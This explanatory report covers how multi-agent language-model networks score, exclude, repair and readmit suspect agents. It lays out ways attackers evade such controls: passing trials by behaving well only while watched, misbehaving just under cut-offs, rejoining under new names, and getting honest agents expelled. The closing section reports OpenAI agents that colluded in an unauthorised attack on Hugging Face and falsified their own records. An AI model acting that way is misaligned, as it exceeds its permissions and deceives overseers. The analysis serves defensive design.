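Ordinary software often combines a time-out with a test. A circuit breaker, for example, is code that sits between a program and a service it depends on. In its normal "closed" state, it passes every request to the service. After too many failures, it "opens" and rejects all requests immediately. Once a set time has passed, it becomes "half-open" and tests the service by letting a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes again, and if they fail, it reopens and the wait starts over.

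A network could do the same with a suspect agent by giving it tasks whose results someone checks before anyone uses them. The second coder, for instance, could write functions for which the team already has tests. Suppose the trial consists of ten tasks and allows one failure. An honest agent that fails 5% of its tasks passes 91% of the time, while a broken agent that fails half its tasks passes about 1% of the time. If the trial allowed no failures, the honest agent would pass only 60% of the time.

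The trial is much weaker against malicious agents. An agent that attacks in one task out of ten passes 74% of the time, and one that recognises the trial can behave well until it ends. Circuit breakers work well in ordinary software because a broken web service can't recognise a trial and change its behaviour.

A trial provides the evidence that a time-out lacks. With the auditor from the earlier example, two clean messages reduce the probability of malice from 25% to about 13%. Under the losses assumed there, that is low enough to readmit the agent with restricted permissions. Eight clean messages in a row reduce it to 1.3%, which justifies full permissions. But the trial has to take place outside normal work, or at a level like Larsen and Moghaddam's "shadow", where the agent only writes drafts.

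Human review can restore trust in an excluded agent without a trial, because a person can re-examine the evidence that led to the exclusion. The reviewer can run the disputed code, check whether the detector often flags the same harmless phrase, or trace an unsafe instruction back to the planner. The network has to keep the original messages for this, because a trust score records the incident only as one more bad outcome.

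Human review could take considerable time. In the network of 100 agents with 2 malicious members, the detector flagged about seven agents, five of them honest. If each case took half an hour, reviewing them would take more than three hours, most of it spent on agents that should not have been excluded. Operators could reserve human review for agents that are hard to replace or that have failed a trial.

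### Repairing or replacing a language-model agent

An operator can do things to a suspected language-model agent that are impossible with a human suspect, such as erasing its memory or starting a new copy within seconds. The best treatment depends on what is wrong with the agent. INFA-Guard, a system by Zhou and colleagues, distinguishes attackers from infected agents and applies a different remedy to each.

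INFA-Guard uses a neural network to analyse the messages between agents and how they change from round to round. For each agent, the network estimates the probability that it is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Infection has to come from a neighbour, so if an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, either the agent is harmless or the system failed to detect the neighbour that infected it. INFA-Guard then reclassifies either the agent or a neighbour, depending partly on whether the signs of infection are increasing.

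Zhou and colleagues' defense replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. Infected agents stay in place, but a language model removes the harmful content from their replies before other agents read them. Zhou and colleagues expect the infected agents to recover as correct information comes to dominate the discussion.

They tested this on teams that discussed questions or used tools for three rounds. For agents running on GPT-4o mini, the table shows the share that gave wrong or harmful answers at the end. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that looks only for attackers.

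| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Hostile tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

The results were similar with the model Qwen3-235B. Zhou and colleagues write that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario, but in their own figures for hostile tools with Qwen3, a defence called AgentSafe had a rate of 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. In teams of 50 agents, INFA-Guard reduced the rate after three rounds from 17.3% to 9.2% without being retrained for teams of that size.

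When parts of the system were removed one at a time, removing the remedies did the most damage, raising the share of wrong or harmful answers to 12.9%. This suggests that repair and replacement add something beyond good detection. In the same experiments, a gentler response brought almost no benefit to AgentXposed, a rival defence that can either redirect a suspect or expel it. Averaged over five tests with each of the two models, the share of wrong or harmful answers was about 39% with redirection, 40% with expulsion and 43% with no defence. AgentXposed probably missed so many attackers that its choice of response hardly mattered.

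INFA-Guard's replacement is a full copy of the least suspect agent, including its role, memory and tools. That works when all agents answer the same question, as in many of these tests, but in the coding team it could replace the second coder with another tester. Copying would also reduce the variety of opinions and duplicate any mistake in the copied agent's memory. DynaTrust's copy, which starts with a clean memory, would suit such a team better if it kept the coder's role.

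Wiping the agent's memory removes any hostile text it has picked up, but also everything useful it has learned about the project. Restoring a version saved before the infection would lose less, if the operator knows when the infection began. Neither method helps if the cause lies outside the memory, such as in the underlying model, a faulty tool or a planner that is still sending hostile instructions.

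Correcting individual messages is milder still. An honest agent that the system misjudges keeps its place and continues to produce evidence that can restore trust in it. INFA-Guard also added little processing, increasing the text that the models read by 7.2% and the text that they wrote by 9.3%. However, a model that removes "harmful" content may also remove an accurate minority opinion. The false information also stays in the infected agent's memory, so the system may have to correct the agent again in the next round.

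Engineers can also intervene inside the model. While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, engineers find a pattern in these numbers that accompanies an unwanted behaviour and shift the numbers away from it. This could correct an agent without deleting its memory or interrupting its work. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out their models usually don't give, and shifting the numbers too far can make the agent worse at its ordinary tasks.

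### When is it still the same agent?

After an agent is repaired, the network has to decide how much of its old record still applies. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent as a combination of an underlying model, a role, a memory and tools. A trust score summarises how the whole combination has behaved, so changing any part makes the score less informative.

If a poisoned memory caused the second coder's errors, they should no longer count against it once the memory is erased. Errors caused by the model's careless reasoning should stay on the record, because erasing the memory doesn't fix the reasoning. If the model has been replaced, even the agent's past good results are weaker evidence of what it will do next.

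One option is to keep only part of the agent's record after a change of model. An agent with 40 good and 10 bad outcomes has a Beta score of 0.79. If the network keeps a tenth of this record, the score falls to 0.71 and its standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The slightly lower score and much greater uncertainty are a reason to watch the agent closely for a while. The right share to keep depends on how much has changed, which someone has to judge.

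The network should also keep a record for each role. A fresh copy that inherited a failing score would be excluded before it had done anything. But if every copy starts with a clean score, three copies in a row could fail as second coder without anyone noticing. That pattern would point to a cause outside the agent's memory, such as its instructions or the messages it receives. Malicious agents can exploit a clean start by returning under a new name, so the network must be able to tell a repaired agent from an unknown one.

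### How language models treat a partner that has failed

Other agents may not rely on a returning agent even after its trust score is restored. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tracked how much language models pay to check a partner's work, as a measure of how they lose and regain trust in it.

Four agents play a series of games in which they have to assemble a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In every round, an agent has three options:

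- It can pass.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a password. If the password is correct, all surviving agents escape, and if it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates a random agent. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes, and everyone else gets nothing.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that sets which games it gets wrong. The others can only infer D's mistakes, either when someone who checks D's puzzle reaches a different answer or when a volunteer dies.

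Some models tend to check more than others, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Chen measured trust as how much less a model checked than that version did. Chen tested six models, with at least 50 games for each version without memory, 5 runs with a reliable D and 10 runs for each pattern of failures. Each run with failures lasted 11 games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

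| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models reduced their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini reduced it by about 40%, but from a low starting point, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed its behaviour.

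Chen reports that trust returned more slowly than it formed. Models checked a partner with a clean record less within a few games. After a failure in the first game, checking declined only gradually, and for most models it had not reached the low level seen with a clean record by the end of the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much on average as if it had no memory, so D's ten correct games brought no overall reduction. Sonnet, however, checked practically the same amount on average with and without the early failure.

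The models also differed in which agents they checked. After one failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory, as an even spread would produce, and Chen concludes that they became more cautious towards the whole team. But Opus aimed only 12% of its checks at D when D was reliable, so by that comparison the failure doubled D's share.

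Two failures in a row did more lasting damage than two failures spread apart. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Adjacent failures changed whom these models checked but barely changed the total number of checks. Chen gives full figures for this comparison only for the two Claude models.

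A trust score with forgetting would instead penalise the spread-out failures more, because one of them is more recent. Chen suggests that the models remember their partner as a short story, in which two adjacent failures become "D is unreliable". The reaction may also be partly reasonable, since failures in a row are more likely than isolated ones to reflect a lasting fault rather than chance.

A good early record protected D with some models but not others. When D failed in games 4 and 5 after three correct games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D in the last three games, compared with 55% when the two failures came at the start. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the later failures led to more suspicion than the early ones. These differences between models are tentative because each pattern had only ten runs.

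Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking everyone, did worst under every pattern. In the runs with failures, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, which did best. Of Flash's deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered and 1% because of a wrong password. Its agents spent their coins and rounds on checking and rarely reached a decision.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safe policy. That is convincing for this game, which penalizes hesitation in every round, but heavy checking might well be worthwhile if a wrong password killed the whole team. The scores also don't show that agents did better because they learned to trust. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4 mini earned more than either Claude model, although it reduced its checking much less because it already checked little.

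D followed a script, so it also could not explain a failure, announce a repair or try to win back trust. All the puzzles were simple arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to more complex tasks such as programming. The other agents carried a running summary from game to game, which preserved their suspicion. An operator who repairs the second coder and resets its score may therefore also have to tell the planner, the tester and the reviewer what was wrong and what has changed, or they could keep checking work that is now sound.

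## How do malicious agents exploit scores and exclusions?

A rule that is lenient enough to keep honest agents despite their mistakes will also keep some attackers. An attacker that knows the rule can misbehave up to the limit it tolerates. A stricter rule lowers that limit, but attackers can respond by returning under new names or getting honest agents excluded.

### How much misbehaviour a cut-off allows

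Suppose a network uses a Beta score and counts each bad outcome w times. An agent that misbehaves in a share q of its interactions settles at a score of about (1 − q)/(1 − q + wq). If the network excludes agents that fall below a cut-off c, an agent can misbehave indefinitely as long as q stays below

(1 − c) / (1 − c + wc)

With a weight of 5 and a cut-off of 0.3, this is 0.7/2.2, or about 32% of interactions.

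| Each bad outcome counts | Budget with a cut-off of 0.3 | Budget with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 70% | 50% |
| 5 times | 32% | 17% |
| 20 times | 10% | 4.8% |

The operator can't shrink the budget below the error rate of honest agents without losing them.

Only detected offences use up the budget. If the network detects 80% of attacks, an agent can attack in about 40% of its interactions. Blocking each detected attack limits the damage, but about 8% of the agent's interactions would still be undetected attacks.

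Rules without a score can also have a budget. The earlier rule that excludes an agent after 5 flags within 20 messages allows 4 detected attacks in every 20 messages indefinitely. A one-strike rule allows only one detected attack for each name the attacker uses. Over 10,000 interactions, the score with the 32% budget would allow about 3,200 detected attacks, so an attacker facing the one-strike rule would need about 3,200 names to make as many.

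### Saving up trust

An attacker can also behave well for a long time and then exploit its good reputation in a run of attacks. The table shows how many consecutive attacks would bring the score of an agent with 100 good outcomes below a cut-off of 0.3, assuming the network detects every attack.

| | Each bad outcome counts once | Each bad outcome counts 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 235th | 47th |
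| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 13th | 4th |

If old outcomes keep their full weight, an agent that has behaved well for longer can attack more times before its score falls below the cut-off. After 1,000 good outcomes, it would take 467 attacks, even with the fivefold penalty. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, four attacks are enough, however long the agent has behaved well.

Forgetting helps much less against an attacker that alternates between good and bad conduct, because it also reduces the weight of past attacks. With the same factor and the fivefold penalty, an agent can attack in every fourth message forever. It can also attack three times in a row, send 13 good messages and repeat. Other rules have different weaknesses, such as TRAP's failure to respond to gradual declines.

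Neither defence helps if the first betrayal does all the damage. Suppose every honest job is worth 1 unit to the network, and an agent may make payments after 100 jobs. If it can then steal 5,000 units in one payment, the network loses far more than the 100 units it gained, whatever happens to the agent's score afterwards. If the agent can never steal more than 50 units before someone checks its payments, the network still gains overall. The limit has to apply to the total of all unchecked payments, since an attacker could otherwise make a hundred small ones in a minute.

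Weighting outcomes by their value, as Jøsang and Ismail allow, also makes it harder to save up trust through small jobs. An agent would then need a hundred 1-unit jobs to earn as much trust as one 100-unit job.

### Three attackers in a simulated team

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026) simulated an attack on *DART*, a system that assigns tasks to language-model agents partly by reputation. The simulation had 19 honest agents and 3 malicious ones that worked honestly until round 30. From then on, one malicious agent corrupted all its outputs, one corrupted 70% and one corrupted 60%.

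DART gives each completed task an anomaly score from 0 to 1, based mainly on whether the task succeeded, how good the output was and whether it passed a separate check. If an agent's average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, DART quarantines it permanently.

| Share of outputs corrupted | Round of removal | Rounds after the attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2 |
| 70% | 41 | 11 |
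| 60% | 50 | 20 |

The attackers that mixed in honest work lasted longest. DART quarantined no honest agents. It also checked outputs individually, which kept 99.3% of the corrupted ones out of later work.

The three attackers received 12.4% of all tasks in the first 50 rounds. That is close to the 13.6% they would have received if DART had ignored reputation, since they made up 3 of the 22 agents. The attackers worked honestly for 29 of those rounds, so their share of tasks doesn't measure the damage they did. In rounds 30 to 64, 12.4% of tasks failed, compared with none before the attacks.

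The attackers disappeared because they crossed the cut-off for quarantine. Their falling reputations probably contributed little. DART picks agents at random, with somewhat better odds for those with higher reputations. The reputation of the attacker that corrupted everything fell from 0.50 to 0.057, but this reduces its odds of getting a task by only about 13% if DART gives equal weight to skill, reputation and workload. That setting did marginally best in tests by Kumal and colleagues.

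An attacker that knew the rule could have avoided exclusion by corrupting exactly three of every five tasks and doing the other two well. Its average anomaly score could hardly have exceeded 0.61, even if each corrupted task received the maximum score of 1. The simulated 60% attacker was caught because at some point it corrupted more than three of its last five tasks. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers that adapt to the cut-off.

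In separate simulations with a cut-off of 0.35, DART detected attackers after 7.3 rounds on average but wrongly quarantined 13.2% of honest agents. Cut-offs of 0.55 or more produced no wrongful quarantines, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds. Even the strict setting would probably let a careful attacker corrupt two tasks in five. All of these results come from simulations by DART's designers, who also programmed the attackers.

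### New names and many names

An agent whose score has dropped to 0.29 can return to 0.5 if the system lets it rejoin under a new name. It gains even more if newcomers start with full trust, as in DynaTrust. Sen lists long-lived members who expect to interact again as one of the essential requirements of a reputation system.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and can take a new name at any time. If established players treated newcomers generously, players would gain by cheating and returning under another name. Newcomers, including honest ones, therefore have to accept worse treatment until they have proved themselves. Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation while names are free. Alternatives are to charge for names or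 to have a trusted body give each participant a single name that the participant can't replace.

A trial period is one way to make newcomers earn trust. Suppose each new agent must complete 20 harmless tasks before it can do anything dangerous, and the network expels it after its first attack. An honest agent that stays for 2,000 tasks spends 1% of them on trial. An attacker that keeps returning must complete 20 honest tasks for every attack, which reduces its attack rate from 100% to about 5%. The trial is a weak deterrent if the tasks take the attacker almost no effort or if one attack is worth much more than 20 tasks.

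An attacker can also use many names at once. It can spread its offences across them so that each score stays acceptable, or have them praise one another and outvote honest agents. Neither trick is available in a team whose operator creates every agent, unless the attacker gains control of how agents are created. An open marketplace where anyone can register an agent lacks this protection.

### Turning exclusion into a weapon

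If a network acts on accusations, an attacker can use them to remove honest agents. Under a one-strike rule, one false report is enough if the network accepts it. With the fivefold penalty and a cut-off of 0.3, one false report still excludes a newcomer, whose score drops from 0.5 to 0.14. The second coder, after eight good messages and no bad ones, would be excluded only after a fifth false report.

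Measures to stop agents from exploiting saved-up trust can make false accusations more effective. Excluding an honest agent with 100 good outcomes takes 47 false reports if old outcomes are never discounted, but only 4 with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Giving less weight to reports from strangers helps, but the attacker can first earn a good record as a reporter.

An attacker doesn't have to lie to get an honest agent excluded if it can make the agent misbehave. In AgentCap, three refused requests in a row put an agent in a sandbox that it can't leave by itself. If hidden instructions in a document tricked an agent into attempting three forbidden payments in a row, no money would be stolen, but the agent would still be taken out of service.

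The same problem exists in the Bitcoin network, where each node checks the data it receives from its peers. *Document discouragement logic with regards to malicious exploitation* (ariard, 2020) describes two ways an attacker can get an honest node punished. The attacker can send the node invalid data that it then passes on, or send invalid data directly while faking the node's internet address. The second method requires considerable control over network infrastructure.

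A node that punishes an address can also harm bystanders who share it. A comment in *p2p* (2022), a discussion of Bitcoin's rules, points out that internet providers increasingly put many customers behind a single address.

The following table compares the attacks described so far.

| Attack | Design it hurts more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below the cut-off | Any rule that tolerates repeated offences | The attacker can continue indefinitely |
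| Saving up trust | Scores with a long memory | A good record pays for many attacks |
| Returning under a new name | Permanent exclusion | The new name cancels the whole penalty |
| Using many names at once | Scores and votes that pool agents' opinions | The names can support one another |
| False accusation | Immediate exclusion | One accepted report removes an honest agent |

### GossipSub and peers that never forward messages

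Two networks in use today take opposite approaches to scores. GossipSub is a protocol for spreading messages through large networks such as Ethereum's. Each node exchanges full messages with a small group of neighbours, called its mesh, and tells other peers only which messages it has seen.

According to *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (2026), every node scores its peers using a weighted sum of several measurements. Peers gain points for time spent in the mesh and for being the first to deliver messages. They lose points for slow forwarding, invalid messages and sharing an IP address with many others, which may indicate one attacker using many identities. Both kinds of credit are capped, and credit for first deliveries also fades, which limits how much trust a peer can build up.

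A node removes a peer from its mesh when the peer's score becomes negative. The peer then loses its credit for time and deliveries but keeps a penalty for poor forwarding, so it can't erase that penalty just by rejoining. The protocol's specification also sets lower cut-offs, at which the node first stops exchanging gossip with the peer, then stops sending it the node's own new messages, and finally ignores everything the peer sends.

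An audit in June 2020, which *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) summarises, rated the scoring mechanism as high risk, partly because a node can leak information about scores. An attacker that knows its score can judge more precisely how much misbehaviour that score allows. The 2021 review adds that attackers might abuse the mechanism to hide malicious nodes or make honest ones look bad. The developers of one Ethereum program had calculated their initial scoring settings from theory and expected to change them after simulations. The reviewers thought it would be hard to establish whether such settings were good enough.

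GossipSub's developers supported their claims of resilience with emulation tests, which run real software on an artificial network. *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (2022) instead models the protocol in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The developers endorsed this model. The analysis found that operators can configure the score so that it penalises good behaviour or ignores bad behaviour.

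It also found attacks that work in any Ethereum network using the settings of the time, whatever its size and layout. Misbehaving peers could refuse to forward any messages on a topic and still keep positive scores, so other nodes never removed them. *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s* (2023), a companion paper, reports that the developers of GossipSub, Ethereum and the storage network Filecoin confirmed the attacks.

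Adding measurements into one score makes this kind of failure possible. If a peer earns 10 points for good conduct elsewhere and can lose at most 8 for forwarding nothing on one topic, its score never becomes negative. More cut-offs wouldn't help, because the peer never reaches the first one. Microsoft's toolkit has a similar weakness, because good marks can offset security violations.

### Why Bitcoin Core dropped its score

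Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin node software, started with a score for peers and later abandoned it. *Request review* (Andresen, 2011) proposed giving peers points for misbehaviour. A node would disconnect any peer with more than 100 points and ban it for 24 hours.

Bitcoin Core's developers made the penalty for misbehaving peers milder before they changed how nodes assess misbehaviour. gmaxwell (2018), in *net*, proposed letting automatically banned peers connect again while a node had room for them. Pieter Wuille, who writes as sipa, gave this milder penalty its current name, "discouragement". sipa (2020) explains in *Replace automatic bans with discouragement filter* that a node doesn't open connections to discouraged addresses or recommend them to others. It still accepts incoming connections from them, but drops these first when it runs out of room. The node stores at least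 the 50,000 most recently discouraged addresses, so an attacker with enough addresses could push out older ones. It clears them all when it restarts. Bitcoin Core still supports bans, but according to comments in its code, it leaves them to the user.

In June 2024, the developers removed the score. Most kinds of misbehaviour already earned the 100 points that triggered the penalty, but some earned only 10 or 20, so a peer was penalised only on the tenth or fifth offence. Each kind of misbehaviour now either leads to immediate disconnection and discouragement or has no penalty. For example, a peer that sends more than 1,000 addresses in one message loses its connection the first time.

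sipa (2024), in *net_processing*, gave several reasons. The different point values looked arbitrary, and a simple rule tells people who write other Bitcoin programs what the network expects of them. A score is also easy to exploit, because an attacker can do just enough to keep it acceptable and waste as many resources as it likes otherwise, or use several addresses. In sipa's view, protection against deliberate waste requires measuring how much bandwidth and computing each peer uses and slowing down the worst ones when resources run short. Discouragement is mainly for peers that are broken by accident.

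The score seems to have mattered little by then. A developer who had monitored ten nodes for several weeks often saw offences worth 100 points but rarely saw lesser ones. Developers had tolerated some offences partly because they feared nodes would disconnect too readily and split the network. *PR 29575*, a set of notes on the change, concludes that this fear was apparently unfounded.

The developers made an exception for honest behaviour that could look suspicious. Differences between computers' clocks can occasionally cause a correctly working node to announce blocks that don't connect to the ones its peer knows. The old software gave points for repeated announcements like this, but the new version doesn't penalise them.

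Bitcoin Core has since become more lenient about invalid transactions. ajtowns (2025), in *net, validation*, argued that discouraging peers for sending them gave no real protection, because attackers could send other unwanted transactions without penalty. A reviewer asked whether this would still hold if developers later made those other transactions harmless. Removing the penalty would also reduce the risk of splitting the network when rules change. According to a developer's comment in *policy* (2026), the change has applied since version 30. Bitcoin Core still immediately discourages peers for other offences, and in May 2026 developers were discussing a proposal, *p2p* (2026), to do the same for another kind of invalid block message.

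The two networks differ partly because they respond to different kinds of misbehaviour. A GossipSub peer may deliver a message late for innocent reasons, so a node needs many observations to identify a bad peer. Bitcoin Core now punishes only offences that correctly working software should not commit, so a single case is strong evidence of a fault. A wrongly discouraged Bitcoin node can usually connect to others, so false positives do little harm. Because Bitcoin Core's response is this mild, its experience doesn't show that immediate, complete exclusion would work as well.

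### When many agents misbehave together

Most methods for handling suspect agents assume that agents misbehave independently or that most of them are honest. Copies of one language model tend to share weaknesses, so they may violate both assumptions.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The figures are uncertain partly because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often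 unreliable, to analyse the enormous records.

About 58% of the agents on the board took part, but the share of all copies that would attack could be different. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and only a small share of them used the board. Many of those had received impossible tasks. The messages on the board also influenced the agents, so a shared model alone can't explain their common behaviour. The LessWrong discussion *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes the report's account of one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to participate.

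The incident nevertheless shows how a group can defeat a system that scores agents one by one. If 700 agents each attacked once and behaved well 99 times, each would still score 0.94, even with the fivefold penalty. The network would suffer 700 attacks, and no agent would come near the cut-off. A jury drawn from the same agents might have a malicious majority, and comparing each agent with its neighbours would make the attackers look normal.

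Punishing individuals may also fail to deter the group. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. Some also falsified the records of their own actions, and investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked. A trust score based on such records would be unreliable even if it treated the agents as a group.

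If agents share a model, evidence about one is also evidence about the others. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that makes its copies attack half the time in a certain situation. Without the flaw, they attack once in 1,000 times. Before any attack, a copy has about a 1% chance of attacking in that situation. After one copy attacks, the probability that the model has the flaw rises to 91%, and the chance that the next copy will attack rises to about 46%. A system that scores each agent separately would lower only the first copy's score.

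A network could keep an additional score for each underlying model and restrict all its copies when that score falls. It would also have to count attacks across the whole group, so that agents couldn't hide them by taking turns. But a false alarm about one copy could then stop every agent running on the same model, and an attacker could try to cause this by tricking a single copy into misbehaving.
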